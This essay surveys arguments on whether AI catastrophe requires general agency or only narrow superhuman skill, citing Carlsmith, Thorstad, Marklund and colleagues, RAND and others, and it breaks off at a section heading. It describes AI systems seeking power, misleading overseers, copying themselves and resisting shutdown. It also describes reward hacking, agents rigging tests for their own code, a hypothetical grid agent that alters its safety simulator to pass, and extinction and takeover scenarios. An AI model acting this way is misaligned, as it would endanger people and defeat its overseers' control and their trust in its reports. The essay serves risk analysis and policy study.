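# Whether catastrophic AI risk requires general agency or only narrow superhuman skill

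## What generality, agency and narrow skill mean

Many researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day cause harm on the scale of a world war or a severe pandemic, but they disagree about what kind of AI that would take. Some have in mind a system that can do nearly any intellectual task, makes long plans, and pursues goals that its makers never intended. Others think a much more limited system would be enough, such as one that is better than every human expert at designing viruses or breaking into computers but has no aims beyond the task its user sets. The disagreement matters for policy because a ban on general agents would remove the danger if only such agents can cause a catastrophe, but would leave much of it in place if narrow skill is enough.

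The general-agent claim is that AI can cause a catastrophe only through a system that is competent across many fields and pursues its own goals. The narrow-skill claim is that superhuman performance in one or a few fields is enough, regardless of what else the system can do, provided that people direct it or it follows simple built-in goals.

The general-agent claim is that general agency is necessary for an AI catastrophe, while the narrow-skill claim is that narrow superhuman skill is sufficient. The two claims are incompatible, but both could be false. A catastrophe might require an AI with broad competence but not one with goals of its own, as when a terrorist group uses a general-purpose adviser that has no aims.

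*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which is among the most rigorous work on dangerous agents, defines a catastrophic outcome mathematically. It gives conditions under which virtually any objective that rates outcomes, rather than rewarding imitation of human actions, leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Under those conditions, capable goal pursuit is enough for catastrophe. Because the proof is about agents, it cannot settle whether something less would also be enough.

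### Who has to have the agency

The claim that catastrophe requires general agency is ambiguous. It could mean that the AI itself must have agency, or only that there must be agency somewhere in the combination of people and AI. Even if every route to catastrophe involves picking a target, ordering the steps and finding another way when a step fails, a person might do that planning rather than the AI.

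The claim is nearly trivial on the looser reading for any deliberate attack, since the attacker is already an agent, but on the stricter reading it is substantive and might well be wrong. The same goes for generality, since a laboratory team already has general competence and may need software only for the one step it cannot manage. Researchers call this kind of deliberate harm "misuse" and the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with AI help "uplift".

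Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, identifies who has agency in each risk by assigning it an "entity", which may be humans, AI, or a combination. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chin lists the model's capability as the hazard but humans as the entity, meaning that a person intends the harm and draws on the model's dangerous knowledge.

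In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger use a similar but earlier and larger grid, which sorts several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the disaster. The power levels run from narrow AI through "young" AI, which is slightly above human level and already improving itself, to "mature" AI, which has taken over the world. Agency may lie with humans (through error, terror, or a gamble for profit), with the AI, with the relationship between the two, with many interacting parties, or with nobody. In the row for present-day narrow AI, they leave the cells for the AI's own agency empty, but the row still includes disasters such as an accident in critical infrastructure, the use of AI in dangerous biotechnology, and a decisive strategic advantage that someone gains with narrow AI.

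Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilization as catastrophic, so they are including narrow AI among the possible causes of those outcomes. But their grid covers conceivable scenarios, and they leave the relative probability of each to future work. The grid does show that the strict reading of "requires" needs an argument, because a catastrophe in which the AI supplies skill and people supply the rest is not contradictory.

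### Two sizes of disaster

The answer may also depend on how bad the outcome has to be. From here on, "catastrophe" means harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or a comparable loss, from which humanity may recover. Chin uses much the same threshold, several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

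Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, show how much extra argument the larger outcome demands. They distinguish three existential endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilization that survivors can never reverse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no influence over where civilization goes. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, E the event that at least one of these endpoints comes about, and Q the probability of avoiding all three given that C has happened. Then

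P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose the chance of catastrophe, P(C), is 10 percent, and the chance of avoiding the endpoints afterwards, Q, is 99 percent. The chance of an existential outcome by this route is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1 percent. Evidence that a narrow system could kill millions helps us estimate P(C) but not Q, which could be high because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees.

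Agency in the AI might matter more here, because an adversary that keeps planning could work against the survivors' recovery after a weapon has done its damage. Human attackers can also keep planning, so this supports the general-agent claim only if they would give up, fail or die before they finished.

The last term in the formula covers existential outcomes with no preceding disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual picture of a sudden, decisive event with an "accumulative" one, in which the harm builds up. Kasirzadeh includes extremely powerful AI that is not general even in the usual picture.

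### Generality

Generality is the number of different kinds of task a system can do well, which is separate from how well it does any one of them. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance, generality and autonomy on separate scales. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work.) The highest level of performance is outperforming all humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid of performance and generality, which lists three existing systems as superhuman but narrow: the chess program Stockfish, the game-playing program AlphaZero, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids.

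Narrow superhuman skill means performing better than the best humans in one or a few fields, whatever the system can do elsewhere. A system can therefore have such a skill without being narrow overall. Researchers say a system has a jagged capability profile when it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for instance, scored the language model GPT-5 at 57 percent of the way to a well-educated adult's range of abilities, with full marks in some areas and zero in another.

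### Agency

Agency is the degree to which a system plans and acts in pursuit of goals across many steps. Many proposed definitions of an agent are loose enough to include a fire, which brings about a certain kind of outcome fairly robustly but has no model of the world and no plan. Carlsmith borrows the fire example from the researcher Katja Grace in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His own argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

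Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the most detailed breakdown of agency in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science and extract four properties, each graded from 0 to 5.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. At level 0 a system acts only as a person dictates, at level 3 it does most tasks alone but needs human input on critical decisions, and at level 5 nobody oversees it.

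Efficacy is a system's ability to change its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive it from how much the system can change and whether it acts in a simulation, in the real world through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. A system with tight limits on its actions in the physical world gets a 3, as does one with almost complete control of a simulation.

At the lowest level of goal complexity, a system pursues a single goal directly. At higher levels, it pursues goals that need long sequences of action, then goals that it has to split into subgoals and balance against one another. Only a level 5 system generates its own goals without limit. Generality, the fourth property, ranges from one task (level 1) through several different fields (level 3) to every mental task humans can do (level 5).

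Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality a component of agency, so under their scheme a narrow agent is by definition less of an agent. Using the scheme unchanged here would settle part of the dispute by terminology. It is better to treat generality separately and describe agents by their autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then grade four real systems:

- AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. It picks its own moves, but nothing it does leaves the board.
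- A Waymo self-driving car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2. It balances safety, speed and comfort on real streets, and its mistakes are hard to undo.
- ChatGPT-3.5, a chat model with no tools, gets 2, 2, 3 and 3. It affects the world through what its readers decide to do.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can also operate a browser and other software, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3.

The systems' rankings differ across these properties. The car is more autonomous than either language model and has more physical effect, but it is narrower than both. AlphaGo ties with Claude on autonomy and is the least general of the four. None of them reaches level 5 on goal complexity, the level closest to "goals of its own" in the general-agent claim.

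Autonomy can also vary independently of the rest of agency. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a hypothetical program whose only tool is a calculator and that runs all day in the background without supervision. It has high autonomy and very little agency. A program with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. They conclude that developers choose a level of autonomy. The same model can be set to wait for approval before every action or to act without approval.

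### Where skill comes in

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales don't measure how well a system performs compared with people, which is what the narrow-skill claim is about. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go better than any human but has one of the most modest profiles on the list.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) describes advanced AI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence, by which he means skill at cognitive tasks. He argues that the most acute risks arise where all three are high. Only humans now have that combination, he writes, and it is what makes them so effective, so a machine with all three could replace people outright and escape their control. He is least worried by systems with just one of the properties, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (intelligent), and considers systems with two both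 more useful and more dangerous.

Aguirre bases a legal proposal on these three properties. Developers of systems high on all three would face strict liability, meaning they are liable for harm even if no one proves fault. Developers of a system that clearly lacks one of the properties could claim ordinary fault-based liability. Instead of systems high on all three, he wants society to build "Tool AI", by which he means powerful systems under guaranteed human control. Others use the term more strictly, for systems that answer, predict or design and leave every action to people.

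The triple intersection plausibly explains how humans might lose control to machines, but it doesn't account for catastrophe in general. Aguirre partly concedes this in a note, where he says that an expert virology system should probably face tighter regulation even if it is narrow and passive. Such a system has only one of the three properties. If it belongs in a higher tier anyway, the number of properties is not what makes it dangerous, and in this case Aguirre is closer to the narrow-skill claim than his diagram suggests.

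The grades below extend Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales to five familiar kinds of system and add a column for skill. They are rough judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several of them by a level.

| System | Skill compared with people | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Above every human | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Above every human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0–1 |
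| Feed-ranking algorithm | Sorts posts on a scale no human staff could match | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Chat model without tools | Expert in some fields, weak in others | 3–4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Coding agent of 2026 | Expert or better at much programming, uneven elsewhere | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3 | 4 |

The chess engine and the protein predictor match in skill and generality, but they work on different subjects, and nobody worries about chess. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that narrow AI could be extremely dangerous if its area of strength is one that can cause harm to people. No scale in the table measures whether a field can cause such harm, so defenders of the narrow-skill claim have to say which fields they mean.

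The feed-ranking algorithm that decides what each user of a social network sees next shows that a system can be highly autonomous without being very agentic. It makes an enormous number of choices without human approval. But it is a simple-goal algorithm, meaning software that optimises one fixed measure, such as clicks, with no wider understanding or plans, and it is hardly more of a planner than Grace's fire.

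The coding agent is a poor example of a narrow system, even when its owner uses it only for software. "Coding" names its job, and the underlying model can usually discuss law or chemistry as well.

### Why the dimensions tend to move together

The dimensions are conceptually distinct, and a designer can vary one while holding the others fixed. In practice they often rise together, partly because they depend on some of the same capabilities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that better reasoning can raise both autonomy and goal complexity, that memory lets a system carry out plans over time, and that access to tools widens what it can affect. A developer who adds all three to a chat model to make it more useful increases every component of its agency at once.

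Training a model on a task that looks narrow can also give it broad abilities. Developers train language models to predict text, but the text covers every subject, and Aguirre points out that a model has to pick up a great many abilities to predict it well. Some jobs that look narrow also need breadth. In one of Aguirre's examples, a fairly small system can drive acceptably most of the time, but driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of how the world works. He concludes that trying hard to increase any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and he doubts that anyone could easily build an extremely general and capable system that others could not make autonomous.

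AlphaFold is an exception, because it has superhuman skill without breadth or any planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that it beats the best scientists at its task. By Aguirre's figures, its developers used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. The correlation therefore depends on how an AI is built. It applies chiefly to systems that start from a large language model, and is weaker for specialised scientific systems with plenty of clean data and a clear measure of success.

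A group that wants an AI with superhuman skill only in virology may find it cheapest to train a general model further in that field. The danger would then come from a narrow skill in a general system, which complicates both the claim that catastrophic risk requires general agency and the claim that it requires only narrow skill.

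## How a general agent would cause a catastrophe

Carlsmith sets out the general-agent argument as six premises about the years up to 2070. Each assumes that the ones before it are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
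4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Because of this structure, the probability of the conclusion is the product of the six probabilities. In April 2021 Carlsmith gave the first premise about 65 percent and the conclusion about 5 percent, which implies roughly 8 percent for the other five premises combined. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate for the conclusion to more than 10 percent.

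### What the three properties contribute

Carlsmith defines a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. He says this condition is weaker than AGI or superintelligence. A system that beat every human at hacking and was mediocre at everything else could qualify. Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold low, and he warns that some systems that meet it may not be very threatening. He personally favours a threshold of AI that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

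Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of an objective. AlphaGo qualifies because it looks ahead through possible moves to win. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify unless it is choosing its output to advance some objective. The objective doesn't have to be long-term, and the planner can consist of several programs, none of which plans by itself.

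AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, however. Its model of the world covers only the Go board, so it cannot represent what would happen if it had more computing power or if someone tried to switch it off. A strategically aware system could predict such outcomes about as well as a person can, and would use those predictions in its plans.

Even a system that is good at only one thing has to understand a good deal about people and institutions to see that money, computers or allies would help it. Carlsmith's argument therefore requires the system to have broad understanding, but not broad skill. Language models probably meet that requirement easily, since training on huge amounts of internet text tends to teach a system about its situation.

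Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect that developers will build such systems. Planning and awareness are useful for many jobs, training a general planner and then adapting it may be the most efficient way to automate work for which there is little data, and both properties could emerge in training without anyone intending them. He puts most weight on usefulness, and would be much less worried if systems without these properties could do the work just as well. He doesn't rule that out, because people have often wrongly predicted that a machine would need a certain human ability to do a human task.

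### Why an agent would seek power

Premises 3 and 4 rest on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek power, resources and its own survival. Whatever an agent wants, it is more likely to get it if it keeps running, keeps its current goals, and has more money, computing power and knowledge, so nobody has to give it a desire for power. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simple AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders also locked ramps away so that the seekers couldn't use them.

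For this to threaten people, the agent also has to have the wrong goal. This can happen when developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI system was supposed to complete a boat race but earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, so it drove in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even with a perfect reward, the system may learn a different goal that happened to coincide with the intended one in training. If a green arrow marks the exit of every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows, and it will then go to the arrow even when a new maze puts it somewhere else.

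Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking agent poses a different kind of danger from a passive hazard. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or resist cleanup. An agent that has to keep running to reach its goal has reason to mislead its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. He contrasts this with an electricity-grid system that should supply two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one. The system has a faulty objective and could do serious harm, but if it doesn't try to keep control of the grid, people can notice the problem and fix it. He therefore finds it hard to see how harm from systems that don't seek power would reach an existential scale.

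That reasoning depends on people having time to respond. It is less reassuring about catastrophes that humanity would recover from, since a fast-moving accident could kill millions before anyone stopped it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but doubts that agents would therefore pursue it to a catastrophic degree, because agents usually care about several things at once. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. For the argument for catastrophe to work, AI agents would have to care so little about people that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity in order to gain more power. Misalignment alone doesn't imply anything so extreme, since an AI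 that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also be misaligned.

Thorstad thinks language models are unlikely to go so badly wrong, because they understand human values far better than the simple game-playing systems in the usual examples. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

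This is weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do. The answer shows that the model knows what people want, but Carlsmith already expected advanced systems to know that. He worries that they might not act on it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* cites a 2026 report by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini that AI agents modified the tests for their own code to score better. An agent that can do this can probably explain why this is cheating, so understanding a rule doesn't guarantee obedience. Thorstad's main point still stands, because rigging a test is far from disempowering humanity, and nobody has shown that a tendency to do the first grows into a tendency to do the second.

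### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more basic objection, that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. One of its premises is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but as claims about different kinds of intelligence. They think an AI would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control. Such an AI could presumably reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so it might not keep a monstrous one. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. But AlphaGo already has superhuman intelligence of that kind, and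 they ask how such a system could ever act outside its game and become a threat.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose an AI wants to maximise the number of paperclips in the world, and something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. It can think about the change, but its only standard for judging which goal is better is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changes its goal. More intelligence wouldn't make the AI kinder, because "killing all humans is bad" is false by its own standard, and intelligent agents are good at avoiding false beliefs. Häggström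 leaves open whether objective moral truths, if there are any, would change this.

Häggström's reply works for an AI with one fixed goal, which is the kind of agent that Thorstad doubts we will get. It doesn't explain how AlphaGo would come to act outside the game of Go. Müller and Cannon quote a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", which already includes breadth. An AI that escaped human control might need no moral insight, but it would need something like Carlsmith's strategic awareness. Müller and Cannon's objection is also limited, since they grant that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

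### A theorem about wrong goals

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy model the problem of wrong goals mathematically. A reward function r\* represents the designer's true preferences, but it is too complex to write down, so the agent gets an approximation, r̂. The agent knows its environment and picks the course of action that scores best on r̂.

They define catastrophe against two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best value a designer can expect from an agent whose behaviour reflects no knowledge of the environment or of r\*. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the best value a highly capable agent produces if its reward function has nothing to do with r\*. V̄ is much lower than V₀ because the agent skilfully rearranges the world into something nobody wanted. Performance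 is catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V† between the two, so a result can be catastrophic in this sense without killing anyone.

The main theorem gives the minimum information about r\* that r̂ must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2)

I is the information, in bits. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. σ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent pursues the best unrelated goal. p is the chance that a capable agent could, if it tried, bring about the outcome that is easiest to bring about. When p is tiny, any given safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so r̂ has to identify a great many alternatives.

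How alarming the bound is depends on the values of its parameters. If p is one in a billion, V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ/2 is 0.001, then D is about 4 bits and the designer must supply about 4 billion bits. That is half a gigabyte, which sounds manageable. Marklund and colleagues consider a much harder case, where specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and the agent needs millions or billions of such outcomes.

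The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of what is attainable, and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The second assumption is unrealistic, since people generalise all the time. Another theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous. They leave other forms of generalisation to future work. The proofs also don't cover agents that keep learning what people want as they act. Nor do they cover models that developers train for a limited time and then freeze, which may not be maximising anything.

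The proof requires the agent to be extremely capable in its own environment, which could be fairly narrow, and does not depend on how many kinds of task it can do. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This risks a catastrophic blackout, though the agent has not tried to take control from anyone. A less capable agent would be safer, and Marklund and colleagues prove that, with tight enough limits on capability, even a reward with very little information can do better than V₀.

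### From damage to extinction

Breadth matters most for the fifth premise, that power-seeking scales up to permanent disempowerment. Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, led a 2025 study of an even more extreme outcome, human extinction. He describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

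They considered whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or hostile geoengineering. Nuclear war would probably not kill everyone even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and dispersed, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Pathogens were a plausible threat. One that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. In the geoengineering case, carbon dioxide wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could, and that is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year.

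Vermeer concludes that an AI would fail unless it had four things:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people, so that it could finish the job after society collapsed.

The first item is debatable, since Häggström's paperclip maximiser would kill everyone as a side effect. The other three require an unusually broad set of skills. Human accomplices might provide some of the access and secrecy, but would find it much harder to keep hunting survivors after their own society had collapsed.

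The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the test is too narrow, because conquerors seldom kill all their opponents. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it needed to do anything else, including causing human extinction. The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would restrict itself to the three methods the researchers thought of.

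The objection is right that humanity could lose its future without a massacre. But the Dutch case is a poor guide to how easy that would be, because the country faced an invading army that could occupy it. An AI would need an equivalent, either machines or people willing to enforce its orders. This requirement differs from Vermeer's, but meeting it still takes more than skill in a single field.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *The Problem* (2024), expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. MIRI thinks the danger comes from generality because AI with human-level breadth would soon surpass people in every field, including economic, scientific and military work. It notes that Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to the best in about a year. It adds that transistors switch at least ten million times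 faster than neurons fire, that developers can add hardware far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain, and that an AI that can do research might improve its own design. The Go record shows that machines needn't stop at human level, but it comes from a narrow system with a clear measure of success. It is weaker evidence of how quickly AI would surpass people at running a war or an economy, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

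Slow feedback is central to Luuk's (2026) case against a sudden takeover in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, lists conditions that would together be sufficient for a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks. A superintelligent agent must exist, have the critical knowledge or acquire it quickly, and quickly use it to gain control over something dangerous. The knowledge and control together must be enough for a catastrophe, and the agent must promptly misuse them. If the plan requires new physical technology, the agent has to wait for experiments and cannot cause a catastrophe that quickly, however intelligent it is.

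Luuk tests this with a simulated agent that searches for useful discoveries. With probability β it picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, a more intelligent agent finds the next one faster by a factor of

M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r],

where β₁ belongs to the more intelligent agent and β₂ to the other. M can never exceed β₁/β₂. For agents with β of 0.9 and 0.1 the ceiling is 9, and the measured advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. Even an agent that always chose perfectly took 902 units of time in a physical setting where tests were slow, compared with 9.4 in a digital one. Adding ten steps that required authorisation cut the more intelligent agent's advantage in the digital setting from 8.6 to 2.8.

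These results partly follow from the model's assumptions. Every test takes a fixed time regardless of the agent's intelligence, so the agent can't devise a quicker experiment, and the ceiling of 9 follows from the values Luuk chose for β. Luuk's argument is also only about speed, whereas Carlsmith's doesn't rely on a rapid takeover. An agent that could stay hidden for years could wait for its experiments to finish. Luuk also points out that an agent with decisive access can have large effects with little intelligence or understanding. If a dangerous system is already in place behind a weak authorisation barrier, the agent's ability to get past that barrier may matter more than its general intelligence.

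### What each size of disaster requires

To cause extinction or permanent disempowerment by itself, an AI would probably need all three APS properties and more breadth than the definition requires. Carlsmith thinks that a planner skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, would be much less dangerous. It might start a disaster, but people could then oppose it in the areas where it was weak. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to manage without human labour. To disempower people permanently, it could keep them alive and working for it, but it would have to keep defeating every attempt to regain control.

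A catastrophe from which humanity recovers requires much less. Carlsmith's fourth premise involves a trillion dollars of damage before humanity loses control of the world. The grid agent could do great harm without seeking power or planning beyond its next performance score, if it had enough skill, a badly chosen objective and access to something many lives depend on. People could also supply the objective and much of the planning.

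Definitions of loss of control that assume a general agent can exclude catastrophes caused by a narrow one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain "an autonomous, general-purpose AI". An agent that could only manage power grid software would fall outside that definition, even if it caused a blackout as bad as one caused by a general agent.

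## Whether a dangerous skill can exist without general ability

An AI that is dangerous in one field and useless in every other may be hard to build. If dangerous skills appear only in systems that can do nearly everything, a rule aimed at general systems will cover the dangerous ones too. But that rule may take effect only after a system is already dangerous if one skill can develop well ahead of the rest.

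### Two ways to reach superhuman skill

Developers can make AI highly skilled at a task by training a specialised system on a single kind of data, as AlphaFold's developers did, or by training a general model that turns out to excel at it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most of modern AI as the second approach. He writes that most methods draw on one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, though from a distance developers seem to build separate techniques for separate abilities.

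Some recent AI hacking skill came from general training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI noticed that its model Kimi K3.1 Pro kept getting better at breaking into software as training went on. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company found two causes, which were security material in the model's general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for good solutions. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. This is slightly overstated, since someone chose the exercises, but they were part of a mix that covered hundreds of fields.

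### Uneven profiles

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, compared seven models from 2025. Three of its tests covered general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified) and hacking exercises (Cybench).

| Model | Knowledge | Software repair | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 89.8 | 63.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Opus 4 | 90.2 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 85.5 | 42.6 | 49.5 |
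| Kimi K2 Thinking | 89.3 | 56.2 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.0 | 54.8 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 89.0 | 44.6 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.5 | 25.4 | 16.7 |

The knowledge scores all lie within five points of each other, while the hacking scores run from 16.7 to 73.5. Part of this difference in spread arises because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. The model with the lowest knowledge score, gpt-oss, has the second-highest hacking score. Hacking seems to go with programming more than with knowledge. Across the seven models, hacking scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with software repair and about 0.3 with general knowledge, though seven models are too few for precise figures.

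Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, had a similar gap between its general ability and its skill at exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) placed it at the level of Claude Fable, one of the strongest models from the American company Anthropic. But The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. A White House adviser alleged that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, which could explain the gap, because a model trained this way would mostly pick up the skills those answers display.

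### Why scores still rise together

Newer models tend to be better at most things at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation, relies on this when it gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which different people answer different questions. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the index, explains that it puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a few test results are enough to place a model. In a common form of the theory, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

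s = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(C − D)]),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If C alone predicted every score, no profile would be jagged. Jaggedness is the gap between the predicted score and the real one.

Two quite different measures of AI ability sped up at around the same time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. The length of task that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, began to grow 40 percent faster that October. Epoch links the change to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of fields jointly, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports "consistent gains in every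 domain".

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) extend the pattern to unwanted abilities. They argue that the scaling that improves a model's code might also bring deception, awareness of its situation and the ability to copy itself. An index of ordinary benchmarks can't confirm this.

A common factor improves every skill from one generation of language models to the next, while the choice of training data and exercises improves some skills more than others. A dangerous skill will therefore usually come with considerable general ability, but a model's general ability is a poor guide to how dangerous it is in any one field.

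### Three skills to watch

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want policymakers to watch AI's skill at cyberattack, virology and automated AI research, and not wait for AI to cross some threshold of general intelligence. They fear that widely available AI hackers and virologists would let terrorists do what only experts or states can do now. Automated research worries them because AI could improve AI so quickly that people lose control of the process.

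The proposal has a practical advantage because researchers can test whether a model writes working exploits but still disagree about what counts as general intelligence. The table above also supports the proposal, at least for hacking, since a regulator who looked only at the knowledge scores would have treated GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 as near equals.

Hacking, virology and AI research may not be the only dangerous skills. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "superweapons" that AI might make possible, including systems that locate nuclear submarines or mobile missile launchers. Such systems could undermine a country's nuclear deterrent without skill in any of those three fields. Hendrycks and colleagues are still concerned about general intelligence. They call superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, the most precarious technology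 since the nuclear bomb, and they propose that states deter one another from racing to build it by threatening sabotage.

### Whether a weakness elsewhere blocks the danger

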